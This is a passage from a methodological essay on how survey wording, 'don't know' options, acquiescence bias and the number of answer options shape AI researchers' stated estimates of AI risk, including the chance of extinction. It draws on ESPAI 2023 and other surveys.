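However, on some questions the effects were much larger than average among people who knew little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien tested everyone with five factual questions and classed those who got none or one right as having low information. In this group, including a "don't know" option moved the balance of opinion by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, 7.2 on abortion and 10 on the estate tax. It barely changed the answers of well-informed people on these questions. On three of the eight questions, the low-information group did not shift in the predicted direction.

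The researchers also estimated how many of the missing "don't know" answers had turned into random ones. Their reasoning can be written as a short formula. Suppose a share *d* of people would choose "don't know" if they could, and a share *r* of those people have no preference and pick at random when they can't. Assume that the rest have the same preferences, on average, as everyone who answers willingly. If a share *p* of the willing answerers support a policy, then measured support without the option will be

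*p* − *d* × *r* × (*p* − 0.5)

With *p* at about 68% and *d* at 15%, a drop of 1 point implies that *r* is 0.01 ÷ (0.15 × 0.18), or 37%, which matches the average that Elkjær and Wlezien report. By their estimate, about 37% of the people who would have said "don't know" were guessing, and the other 63% had a preference but would have chosen it to save effort. The share guessing was 73% among people with low information and 4% among the best informed.

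These estimates are very uncertain. The 1-point drop has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the average share guessing could be anywhere from 0% to roughly 80%.

The estate tax result also suggests that random guessing doesn't fully explain the distortion. When the option was available, 56% of the low-information group said "don't know", and 61% of the rest wanted to eliminate the tax. If all of the 56% had guessed at random in the version without the option, support for eliminating the tax would have been 0.56 × 0.11, or about 6 points, lower, but it was 10 points lower. The extra 4 points could be due to chance, or people who knew nothing about the tax may have leaned toward keeping it, perhaps because that felt safer.

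A probability question has no natural equivalent of the even split. Invented answers will cluster around whatever number seems respectable, which might be 5%, or 50% for people who use it to mean "no idea". Respondents who don't know the topic could therefore pull the result up or down.

Asking respondents how sure they are is worthwhile, but it can't replace a "don't know" option because it won't identify everyone who made up an answer. When Elkjær and Wlezien asked, respondents who were offered the option were somewhat surer of the answers they gave, especially on the estate tax. But even on that question, 79% of those who answered said they were fairly or extremely sure.

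### The middle of the scale

A respondent who doesn't want to admit ignorance can also pick "neither agree nor disagree". This is a truthful answer for someone with no opinion, and it looks better than "don't know".

*Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) found that most people who chose the middle answer to some questions had no opinion. In 2008, interviewers asked each of 3,113 British adults one of three questions, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. The researchers chose these subjects because many people would have no opinion on them. Interviewers then asked anyone who picked the middle answer whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or didn't really have one.

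| Subject | Middle answers that meant "no opinion" | Middle answers that were neutral |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% |

The team tested the obvious remedy, adding a "don't know" option, on a new sample of 2,084 people. For the question about the European Commission, the share saying "don't know" rose from 24% to 31%, but the share choosing the middle answer stayed at about 24%. The extra "don't know" answers came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. For the question about genetically modified food, the option made almost no difference to the results.

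People who chose the middle option to hide that they had no opinion were also more interested in the subject than people who admitted having none. On the question about the European Commission, 46% of those who hid it said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who admitted it. The team thinks this is because interested people are more embarrassed to have no opinion. That should apply to AI researchers too, although embarrassment is probably weaker in an anonymous online survey than in front of an interviewer.

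The middle answers in ESPAI 2023 are suspect for the same reason. Grace and colleagues described the argument that AI could speed up its own development and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, then asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)". Some respondents must have weighed the argument and found it evenly balanced. Others may have had no idea and chose "even chance" because it was the closest option. A follow-up like the British one would separate these two groups, and only people who chose the middle would have to answer it.

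### What a filter question removes

A filter question is stricter than a "don't know" option because it keeps unfamiliar respondents from seeing the main question. How many people it removes depends on the wording. Anyone with a hunch can answer yes to "Do you have an opinion on this?", while a yes to "Have you thought much about this?" requires prior thought.

Cobb and Nance (2011) show in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences* how much a filter can alter a result. They asked 663 adults in North Carolina how often they thought about trade policy, then whether they favored more regional free trade agreements. Everyone was asked both questions, so they could compare the people a filter based on the first question would have removed with those it would have kept.

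When North Carolinians were first asked about trade agreements, 51% said they were neutral, and slightly more of the others opposed the agreements than favored them. When the researchers pressed the neutral people to choose a side, a majority of the whole sample favored the agreements. But among the 17% who thought about trade often or a lot, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. A pollster who pressed everyone to choose would therefore have reported that the state supported trade agreements, while one who counted only that 17% would have reported that it opposed them.

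Cobb and Nance did not assign these methods at random, and people who think a lot about trade differ from their neighbors in other ways; some had probably lost a factory job. The filtered result may therefore not be closer to what the rest of the state would have concluded after some thought.

In ESPAI 2023, filtering out people who had thought little about the subject would have left the median on long-run outcomes roughly the same, but it would probably have raised the result on the extinction questions.

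For an expert survey, Cobb and Nance's approach seems better than a true filter. Asking everyone the main question and recording how much each respondent had thought about it lets readers filter the answers themselves, using whatever cutoff they think is right.

### Whether the results apply to AI researchers

Almost all of this evidence comes from the general public, and in Krosnick's experiments people with little schooling were the most likely to choose the no-opinion option. If AI researchers are less likely to use it as a shortcut, the main argument against offering it is weaker.

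Less reassuringly, the same study found that respondents chose the option more often late in a questionnaire and when they answered privately. Both conditions applied when AI Impacts asked about extinction near the end of an online survey. Typing a probability also takes more effort than choosing between "support" and "oppose", so a busy professor who could have given a thoughtful estimate might choose "don't know" instead.

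Elkjær and Wlezien compared people by education as well as by political knowledge, and found similar but weaker effects for education. This suggests that knowing about the subject does more than schooling to stop people from inventing answers when they can't choose "don't know". If so, a machine learning researcher who has never considered extinction may answer more like a voter who knows little about politics than their PhD would suggest.

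That evidence is only indirect, because few people in an ordinary online panel have research training, and researchers may be more willing than most people to skip a question if they think any answer would be baseless. Skipping rates in AI surveys give some idea of how often this happens.

### What AI surveys have offered

ESPAI 2023 respondents could skip every question but one, and on average about 4% of those who saw a question skipped it. That is many times the rate among Elkjær and Wlezien's respondents, so researchers seem more willing to skip. But it is far below the roughly 23% who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The most skipped question was about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and 90.3% of those who saw one version of it answered.

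The survey almost certainly had no "don't know" option for extinction, because the only extinction answers that Grace and colleagues report discarding are two numbers outside the range from 0 to 100. Respondents could skip the question, but few did. Its three versions received 2,637 usable answers in total, and at most 2,704 people can have seen one, because that is how many had answered the compulsory question on long-run outcomes. At least 97% therefore gave a number. Even if everyone who didn't was among the 621 people who had thought little about the subject, almost nine in ten of those 621 gave one.

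On two other sets of questions, AI Impacts did offer an "I don't understand" option. One set asked how much concern 11 possible scenarios deserve, and between 2 and 22 people out of more than 1,300 chose the option for each scenario. The other asked how likely AI systems in 2043 are to have each of 11 traits, and between 2 and 18 people out of roughly 660 chose it for each trait. These small numbers are good evidence that the wording was clear, but they provide little evidence about non-attitudes, because a person can understand what it would mean for AI to seek power and still have no view on whether it will.

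The NLP Community Metasurvey, run by Julian Michael and colleagues, gave respondents more ways to avoid taking a side. It asked whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each statement, with no middle option. They could instead say that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to answer.

Separating the first two reasons is particularly useful when surveying experts. A researcher who thinks it is meaningless to put a probability on extinction has an opinion about the question and may have thought about it for years. A single "don't know" option would group this person with colleagues who had never considered the subject. In ESPAI, this researcher could only leave the extinction question blank or enter a number they didn't believe.

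The opt-out answers affect how to read the Metasurvey's best-known result, that 36% agreed with the statement about an AI catastrophe. Grace and colleagues quote this alongside the 64% who disagreed. The two figures add up to 100%, so they must exclude anyone who opted out, and the 36% is a share of only the people who took a side. If 10% of respondents had opted out, those who agreed would be 32% of everyone who saw the statement, and if 25% had, they would be 27%. Anyone quoting the figure should also give the number of opt-outs.

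The Pew Research Center offered a "not sure" option in a survey published in 2025, which put many of the same questions to about 1,000 American AI experts and to the public. Asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 76% of the experts expected benefit and 15% expected harm. About 9% were unsure or didn't answer, compared with about a third of the public. Evidently, few experts choose "not sure" when they know the subject well. But AI's effect on their own lives is much more familiar to them than human extinction, so more than 9% would probably choose "not sure" on the risk questions.

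### Offering the option without losing the answers

A questionnaire can offer a "don't know" option and still collect guesses from some of the people who choose it. Under the box for the probability of extinction, it could offer the options "I haven't thought about this enough to give a number" and "I don't think this question has a meaningful answer". It would then ask anyone who chose the first for a rough guess, which they could decline to give.

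This would produce one median for people who answered willingly, which readers who worry about non-attitudes could use, and another that included the guesses, which readers who agree with Krosnick could use. It would also discourage people from choosing "I haven't thought about this enough" as a shortcut, since that answer leads to another question. The permission to decline matters because the respondent who complained to Elkjær and Wlezien objected to a follow-up that offered no way to say "don't know" again.

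A survey as large as ESPAI 2023 could test the format by giving it to a random half of respondents and the plain number box to the rest. If 20% of the first half chose an alternative to giving a number, comparing the remaining answers with those from the other half could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points or more in the share who put the risk at 10% or higher. The test would also show how many AI researchers say they have no view on extinction when given the option.

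## Choosing between agree/disagree statements and direct questions

The format of a question can affect how people answer it. Surveys often present a statement and ask whether people agree with it, as Field did with nine claims about AI and the NLP Community Metasurvey also did. This format is convenient because the same set of answers fits every topic, but it is prone to acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

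The alternative to an agree/disagree statement is a direct question. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, give the example of health. A survey can ask how far people agree that their health is excellent, or ask them to rate their health from excellent to bad. These rating options are "item-specific", meaning that the designer wrote them for that question.

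### Why people agree

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations for acquiescence, each with some evidence behind it. Some people are agreeable by temperament and don't like to contradict. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer to someone who seems to know more. Acquiescence can also come from satisficing, because people tend to test a claim by looking for reasons it might be true. A respondent in a hurry finds one and agrees before considering the reasons against.

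Politeness should matter less in an online survey, as Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that people acquiesce more when an interviewer is present. Professors also seem unlikely to defer, although some may defer to a safety specialist on AI risk. For a survey of AI researchers, the most worrying explanation is that respondents look for reasons to agree with a statement, because even confident, careful people could do this.

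A researcher who has never thought about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive might read Field's statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", remember a chatbot inventing a reference last week, and agree. If the statement had been that AGI is close enough to worry about, she might have remembered the same chatbot fixing her code, and agreed with that. She would be sincere both times. Someone who follows the debate would think of both kinds of evidence whichever statement she read, so acquiescence should be more common among unfamiliar respondents.

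### Reversing the statement

In their 1981 book on survey questions, Schuman and Presser described a simple way to detect acquiescence. They asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% did. They asked a comparable group about the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed.

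A small model shows how to separate opinion from acquiescence. Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with anything, and that a share *q* of the rest hold the view in the statement. Then the shares agreeing will be

statement: *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*

reversal: *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

The two agreement rates add up to 1 + *a*, so *a* is the excess over 100%. If 60% agree with a statement and 55% agree with its reversal, *a* is 15%. Subtracting that from 60% leaves 45% of respondents who agreed with the statement because they believed it. Since 85% considered what it said, *q* is 45/85, or about 53%. With Schuman and Presser's figures, *a* is 17% and *q* is about 52%.

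The calculation assumes that the two groups are alike, that acquiescence is equally common in both, and that nobody disagrees with everything. It also assumes that the statements are exact opposites. In an example from Saris and colleagues, one group reads that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient and another that they "rarely" do. Anyone who thinks doctors do so half the time will disagree with either statement, which lowers the total and hides some of the acquiescence.

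Finally, the calculation assumes that there is no neutral answer. With one, the total can fall below 100% even if many people acquiesce, as in this invented example:

| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Reversal | 45% | 20% | 35% |

A better comparison here is between the 50% who agree with the statement and the 35% who disagree with its reversal. Without acquiescence, these percentages would be equal, because both would be the share of people who hold the view. The 15-point difference is *a*, provided that the same share of people choose the neutral answer in both groups.

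We also can't tell from the model how the people who agree with anything would answer if they had to choose. Schuman and Presser asked another group directly whether individuals or social conditions were more to blame, and about 46% chose individuals, compared with the model's 52%. The gap could be due to chance, or the people who agree with anything may have leaned toward blaming social conditions.

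Acquiescence inflates agreement most when few people hold a view. If 15% of respondents agree regardless of what a statement says, and only 5% believe it, then 19% will agree, nearly four times the share who believe it. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, 36% agreed that an AI catastrophe was plausible. Correcting for acquiescence would lower that figure to 33% if 5% of respondents agree regardless, and to 25% if 15% do.

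### How much acquiescence to expect

Seth Hill and Molly Roberts used reversed statements in a 2023 paper on conspiracy theories and political facts. They asked 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. On all but one question, more people endorsed the claim when that meant agreeing with a statement than when it meant rejecting the reversed version. For example, 64% endorsed the claim that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016 when they read it as a statement, but only 22% did when they read the reversal. Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem.

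Some of the effect came from careless or dishonest respondents. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) repeated one of the American experiments in August 2025 with 2,193 people on the original online platform and 3,036 on a higher-quality panel. The average difference between the two wordings was 15 percentage points in the original experiment, 12 points in the repeat on the same platform, and 5 points on the better panel.

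The new experiments also changed the finding on education. Hill and Roberts had originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more. But the survey vendor had coded 14 people with missing education data as −3105 on an eight-category scale, which distorted the result. Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction. With those 14 people removed, people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce most. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern on the original platform, but no link with education on the better panel. They concluded that the pattern came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, including people who falsely claimed to have advanced degrees.

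AI Impacts and Field mostly contacted published authors by email, so few of their respondents can have been pretending to be researchers. The 5 points from the better panel are therefore a more sensible starting guess for AI researchers than the 15 from the original experiment. It is only a guess, because the questions were about American politics and nobody has run the experiment on AI researchers.

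It is less clear whether ignorance of a subject increases acquiescence. According to Pew Research Center, research shows that less informed people agree with statements more often. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence in China than in the United States, and suggested that this might be because many of the claims were about American events that Chinese respondents had never heard of. But Cruz and colleagues found no correlation between acquiescence and a four-question test of political knowledge. The test covered which party controlled Congress and what offices two public figures held, so it could easily have missed whether someone had heard of a particular rumor.

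Strong interest in a subject doesn't seem to keep people from acquiescing either. In an interview with IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, Hill called it surprising that committed liberals and conservatives had acquiesced more than less political people. Dishonest respondents may also explain part of this.

### Field's statements

Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety, along with counterarguments, from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts. He turned the nine most common objections into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a neutral midpoint. The table gives the share who agreed with each of three statements and each group's average rating.

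| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

If the same people answered each question, at least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that these risks are overstated. Only 23% did not agree that researchers should be concerned, so even if all of them agreed that the risks are overstated, another 20% of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Similarly, at least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to worry about.

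This looks like acquiescence but may not be, because the statements are compatible. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% may think both that it deserves researchers' concern and that colleagues who put it at 50% are exaggerating. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away may still worry that terrorists will misuse current systems.

On average, academics and people in industry leaned toward agreeing with both statements about catastrophic risk, while safety researchers strongly agreed with one and disagreed with the other. This could be because unfamiliar respondents were more likely to agree with a statement whatever it said, or because they held more moderate opinions. The sample included only about ten safety researchers.

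Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, so at most 17% can have agreed with every statement. But many people may acquiesce only when a statement sounds reasonable, and the statement about researchers' concern sounds very reasonable.

Field included statements on both sides of the debate. This helps when a researcher combines the answers into an overall score, since someone who agrees with everything won't look consistently worried or relaxed. Including both sides doesn't correct the individual percentages, which are what people quote. That would have required reversing each statement for a random half of the sample, and with 111 respondents the margin of error on *a* would have been about 19 percentage points.

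Disagreement with these statements is also hard to interpret. A person who disagrees that the risks are overstated may think they are understated or described accurately. The statement about AGI combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it will be harmless has no good answer.

### Questions that present one argument

ESPAI mostly avoids agree/disagree statements, but in two places respondents read an argument for one side and then judge it. One argument is that AI could speed up its own development, which respondents rated on a five-point likelihood scale. The other is a concern raised by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, that a highly advanced system will carry out a request literally, even if the result is not what people wanted.

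After reading a summary of Russell's argument, 41% of respondents in 2023 called the problem it describes "very important" and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Grace and colleagues also report that 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems, which is some evidence that they weren't just approving of whatever the survey presented.

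A one-sided argument can raise agreement in two ways. Some respondents will endorse whatever claim they read (acquiescence), and others will find the argument convincing and change their minds (persuasion). Persuaded respondents give sincere opinions, but they have just heard one side, and a researcher who had never considered the question may have no rebuttal ready.

A survey could separate acquiescence from persuasion by varying both the argument and the statement that follows it. Random groups would read an argument either for or against a rapid acceleration of AI progress. Each group would then see either a statement that the acceleration is likely or its reversal, with no neutral answer. The results might look like this:

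| Argument shown | Agree it is likely | Agree it is not likely | Acquiescence (*a*) | Hold the view (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 70% | 45% | 15% | 65% |
| Against | 55% | 60% | 15% | 47% |

In this invented example, 15% of people agree with any statement, and the choice of argument shifts everyone else's answers by about 18 points. Adding two groups that read no argument would show whether the argument for acceleration or the one against it moved people more.

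ESPAI 2023 provides only a rough comparison. The median respondent gave the argument for rapid acceleration within five years an even chance. On a separate question without the argument, the median chance of a dramatic increase in the rate of technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. An even chance within five years is plausible given those two answers, so there is no clear sign that the argument inflated the result. But the questions differ in too many ways to rule it out. (The published chart of responses to the argument labels "quite likely" as 0–20% and "quite unlikely" as 81–100%, presumably by mistake.)

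Field tested four short readings, one of them an excerpt from Russell, and found no clear change in opinion. But with that many readings and only 87 people reaching the last part of the survey, he could have missed a moderate effect.

Acquiescence can't directly explain ESPAI's results on extinction, because respondents entered a probability and had no statement to agree with. But asking for a number doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hill and Roberts found differences between original and reversed statements even when people gave the probability that a statement was true. Similarly, a question that mentions only extinction may lead people to think of ways it could happen and neglect reasons it might not.

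### Comparing the alternatives

A designer can avoid one-sided statements in three main ways. The table applies each to Field's statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated.

| Format | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced statements | Half of respondents read that the risks "are generally overstated", and half that they "are not generally overstated" | Disagreeing with a negative statement is confusing |
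| Forced choice | "Do people generally overstate these risks, or not?" | People without a view still have to pick a side |
| Item-specific scale | "Do people greatly overstate, slightly overstate, accurately describe, slightly understate or greatly understate these risks?" | People without a view may choose the middle |

Of these formats, only balanced statements measure acquiescence, and they keep half the sample comparable with earlier surveys. Hill and Roberts suggest averaging the share who agree with the statement and the share who disagree with its reversal. If those shares are 60% and 45%, the average is 52.5%, almost the same as the model's 53%. The two methods differ more for rare views. If the shares are 19% and 5%, the average is 12%, while the model's estimate is about 6%. The average assumes that acquiescence shifts everyone's answers slightly, and the model assumes that a few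 people habitually agree, so a designer should publish the results for both wordings.

Pew Research Center recommends asking people to choose between alternative statements, and found in an experiment that this gave a very different result from agree/disagree. Cruz and colleagues favor a version from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys. It asks people which of two opposing statements is more likely to be true, then how confident they are. The order of the statements should be random, because people who fill out a questionnaire themselves tend to choose options near the top.

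Respondents who are unfamiliar with a topic may still have no opinion when a question forces them to choose a side. Suppose again that 15% of people would agree with anything and that 5% of the rest hold a view. If that 15% pick a side at random, the view will get about 12% support. This is less than the 19% an agree/disagree question would produce, but still more than double the true figure.

The best evidence for item-specific scales comes from experiments by Saris and colleagues in the European Social Survey, which covers random samples of people in many countries. They asked the same people about several opinions in more than one format. Answers that reflect real opinions, rather than how someone uses a particular scale, should be consistent across formats, so the researchers could estimate how much of the variation in answers came from opinions and how much from random error or the format.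 Agree/disagree questions produced much lower-quality answers than item-specific ones.

Earlier studies had given mixed results, and the European experiments were about familiar matters such as visits to the doctor. Even so, item-specific answers have become more popular. Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence* that the American National Election Study had recently adopted them.

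Questions with item-specific scales can still be one-sided. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", while 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". Respondents could not acquiesce by ticking "agree", but the question mentioned only misunderstanding as a cause of concern. A fairer question would be whether people's concerns come mostly from misunderstanding the research, mostly from understanding it, or from both about equally.

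For most questions about AI risk, an item-specific scale that covers both sides seems the best choice, with a separate way to say "I have no view" so that respondents without one don't have to pick the middle answer. Forced choice is better suited to questions with two clear positions, such as whether advanced AI will develop drives of its own. If a team wants to track answers to an old agree/disagree statement, it can give the original wording to a random half of the sample and the new question to the other half. Comparing the two would also show how much the change of format affects AI researchers' answers.

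## Asking for the probability of extinction

ESPAI 2023 asked for the risk in four ways. Each person divided 100% among the five long-run outcomes and also answered one of three questions asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The table uses the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues.

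| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from "future AI advances", but "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

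Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. But the median answer to the question about control was twice the median answer to the general question. The mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, nearly three standard errors. In 2022, the mean was also higher for the question about control, by almost 5 points, though fewer than 170 people answered each version.

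Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this pattern in a 1983 paper. They asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people the next year, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, presumably because the earthquake made the flood easier to imagine. A named cause should help most when respondents don't already have one in mind. A researcher who knows the arguments about loss of control will think of them whichever question she gets, while an unfamiliar respondent may need the question to supply the idea. (Some people may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people lost control, which would justify a higher number.)

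The 100-year limit made less difference than one might expect. It lowered the share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more from 47% to 41%, and the mean by a little under 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps most respondents who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century, or perhaps respondents paid little attention to the limit.

### What "disempowerment" adds

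AI Impacts widened the three questions beyond extinction to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Katja Grace thinks there is some evidence that the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She also warns that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so a headline about the "risk of extinction" can mislead.

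In writing on AI safety, "permanent disempowerment" usually means that humanity has lost control of its future for good, but someone meeting the phrase for the first time could easily think of unemployment or inequality. About half of the 2023 respondents had already rated 11 worrying scenarios, including one in which "near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless". Someone who had just considered that scenario might well count it as severe disempowerment, and it is much more likely than extinction.

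A survey designer could ask for the two probabilities separately. This would show what respondents mean, but it would probably also raise the total, because people tend to give some probability to every option they see.

### What a number given on request can show

Economists have asked survey respondents for probabilities since the early 1990s. The main reason, according to Manski (2004), is that researchers who don't ask have to assume what people expect, and those assumptions are hard to defend. But many of these surveys ask about things like losing a job, which most workers have thought about, whereas respondents asked for the probability of extinction may be considering it for the first time.

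Surveys about inflation show how a question can create a concern. Few households mention falling prices when they are free to choose which outcomes to describe, but many give falling prices some probability when the questionnaire lists them as a possibility.

Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey question that avoids suggesting the answer. The organization asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. The other 76% would presumably still give a probability if a survey asked them about AI directly. O'Donovan and colleagues' open question to researchers about their worries also avoids suggesting the answer, and it drew few mentions of existential risk.

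People can be confident of a number they have only just thought of. In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, asked 395 Americans on an online work platform how likely humanity was to go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that 49 of them volunteered afterwards that they rarely or never thought about the subject. Yet the median confidence in the 50-year estimate was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. One reader of the results suggested that respondents may have typed 1% because it felt like the bottom of the scale, then reported how sure they were that extinction was very unlikely, not how sure they were of the 1% figure.

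Grace defends asking because even rough guesses can refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The guesses show that most researchers won't rule extinction out when asked, which isn't quite the same as being worried. Answers to open questions are better evidence of worry.

### How an unsure respondent arrives at a number

Most people round their probabilities. In a 2010 paper, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari examined how older Americans answered a long series of questions about the percent chance of events. Most answers were multiples of 5, although people used smaller steps close to 0 and 100. Some people answered only 0, 50 or 100. Manski and Molinari proposed judging how coarsely each person rounds from all their answers, and then treating each answer as a range. An answer of 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15% if the person answers everything in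 tens, but it probably means about 10% if the same person has written 3% and 12% elsewhere.

AI Impacts could do this with its own data. Half of its respondents estimated the chance that AI would be able to perform each of four tasks by each of three dates, which gives up to 12 other probabilities per person.

Because respondents round their answers, the median can stay the same even when many of them change their estimates. On the five-outcome question, 42% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 5%, 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more. If nearly all of the middle group wrote exactly 5%, the median would stay at 5% even if 7% of respondents moved from that group to a lower answer, or 11% moved to a higher one. Something similar happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38% and the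 mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years.

Respondents also use 50% to mean "no idea". Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that the surplus of 50% answers in many surveys comes from people who have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind, not a number. In further work with colleagues, they found that fewer people do this when they see a scale marked from 0 to 100 than when they fill in an empty box, as in ESPAI's extinction questions. These 50% answers raise the mean far more than the median. If 10% of respondents write 50% because they have no idea and everyone else averages 10%, the mean will be 14%.

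The number of options matters too. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen gave partition dependence its name in a 2005 paper, in which they proposed that people start by giving each listed option an equal share and then adjust toward what they believe, but not far enough. If *k* is the number of options and *w* is the weight that remains on equal shares, then

stated probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* ÷ *k*

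Suppose a researcher believes the probability of extinction is 0.1%, but her answer gives that belief only three quarters of the weight and gives the other quarter to an equal split among the options. If the question has five options, she will answer 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 5%. A question that asks only for the chance of extinction has two options, extinction and no extinction, so she will answer 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 13%. Her belief contributes less than 0.1 percentage points to either answer, and the rest comes from the question's format.

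Fox and Clemen found that the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit probabilities professionally, were still prone to it. Having thought about extinction before may therefore protect a machine learning researcher more than skill with probabilities does.

### Why the means differ and the medians don't

The mean answer was 9% on the five-outcome question and 16.2% on the first single-number question, while the median was 5% on both. Partition dependence, the tendency to shift answers toward an equal share for each option, could explain the gap between the means. An equal share is 20% with five options and 50% with two, so a 7.2-point gap implies that respondents gave the equal share a weight of 7.2 ÷ 30, or 24%. The average belief behind both answers would then be about 5.5%.

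However, the medians rule out the simplest version of this explanation. If everyone left 24% of the weight on equal shares, nobody could have answered less than 12% on the single-number question, but at least half of respondents answered 5% or less.

Another version, in which 24% of people answer with equal shares and the rest report their beliefs, produces the same two means. Those people would have written 20% five times on one question and 50% on the other, and 24% is also too many. The middle half of answers to the single-number question spanned 19 percentage points and started no higher than the median of 5%, so no more than a quarter of people can have answered above 24%. Some of those surely believed what they wrote. Answers of 50% could account for part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

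Anyone could check this in the public data by counting the people who gave each of the five outcomes 20% and then put extinction at 50%.

The 2022 results are a problem for any explanation based on the number of options. AI Impacts asked almost the same questions in 2022 as in 2023, but the 2022 means were 14% and 15.7%, a gap of only about 2 points. With 149 people answering the single-number question, chance could have moved that gap by 4 points either way, which still leaves it short of the 7-point gap in 2023. Something other than the number of options probably widened the gap that year.

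One possible explanation is that the list of worrying scenarios came before the five-outcome question. After thinking about misinformation and inequality, people may have moved some of their probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". AI Impacts showed the list to a random half of respondents, so it could check this by comparing their answers with those of the other half.

The wording could also explain some of the gap, because the single-number questions include disempowerment. "Extremely bad" is strictly the broader category, since it should cover extinction, disempowerment and other disasters, but the five-outcome question gives only extinction as an example. A respondent who imagines humanity living comfortably under the control of machines might call that "on balance bad" or even neutral. The five-outcome question also tells people to assume that HLMI will exist, which ought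 to raise the answer, and makes them consider good outcomes at the same time, which probably lowers it.

To isolate the effect of the options, a survey would have to keep the wording constant. It could give everyone the same definition of a catastrophe, then ask a random half of respondents for its probability in a single box and present it to the other half as one of five outcomes. With 650 people in each half and answers as varied as ESPAI's, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points between the means would be unlikely to arise by chance.

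### The experiment with odds

A much larger format effect appears in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues. They work with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, and the report is mainly about a forecasting tournament. But they also surveyed 912 college graduates about extinction, asking for percentages. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, they changed the method. They first showed participants ten examples of probabilities, including:

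- 1 in 2, that a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000, that lightning kills a person at some point in their life
- 1 in 10 million, that a random newborn becomes president of the United States

They then asked participants to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
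| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

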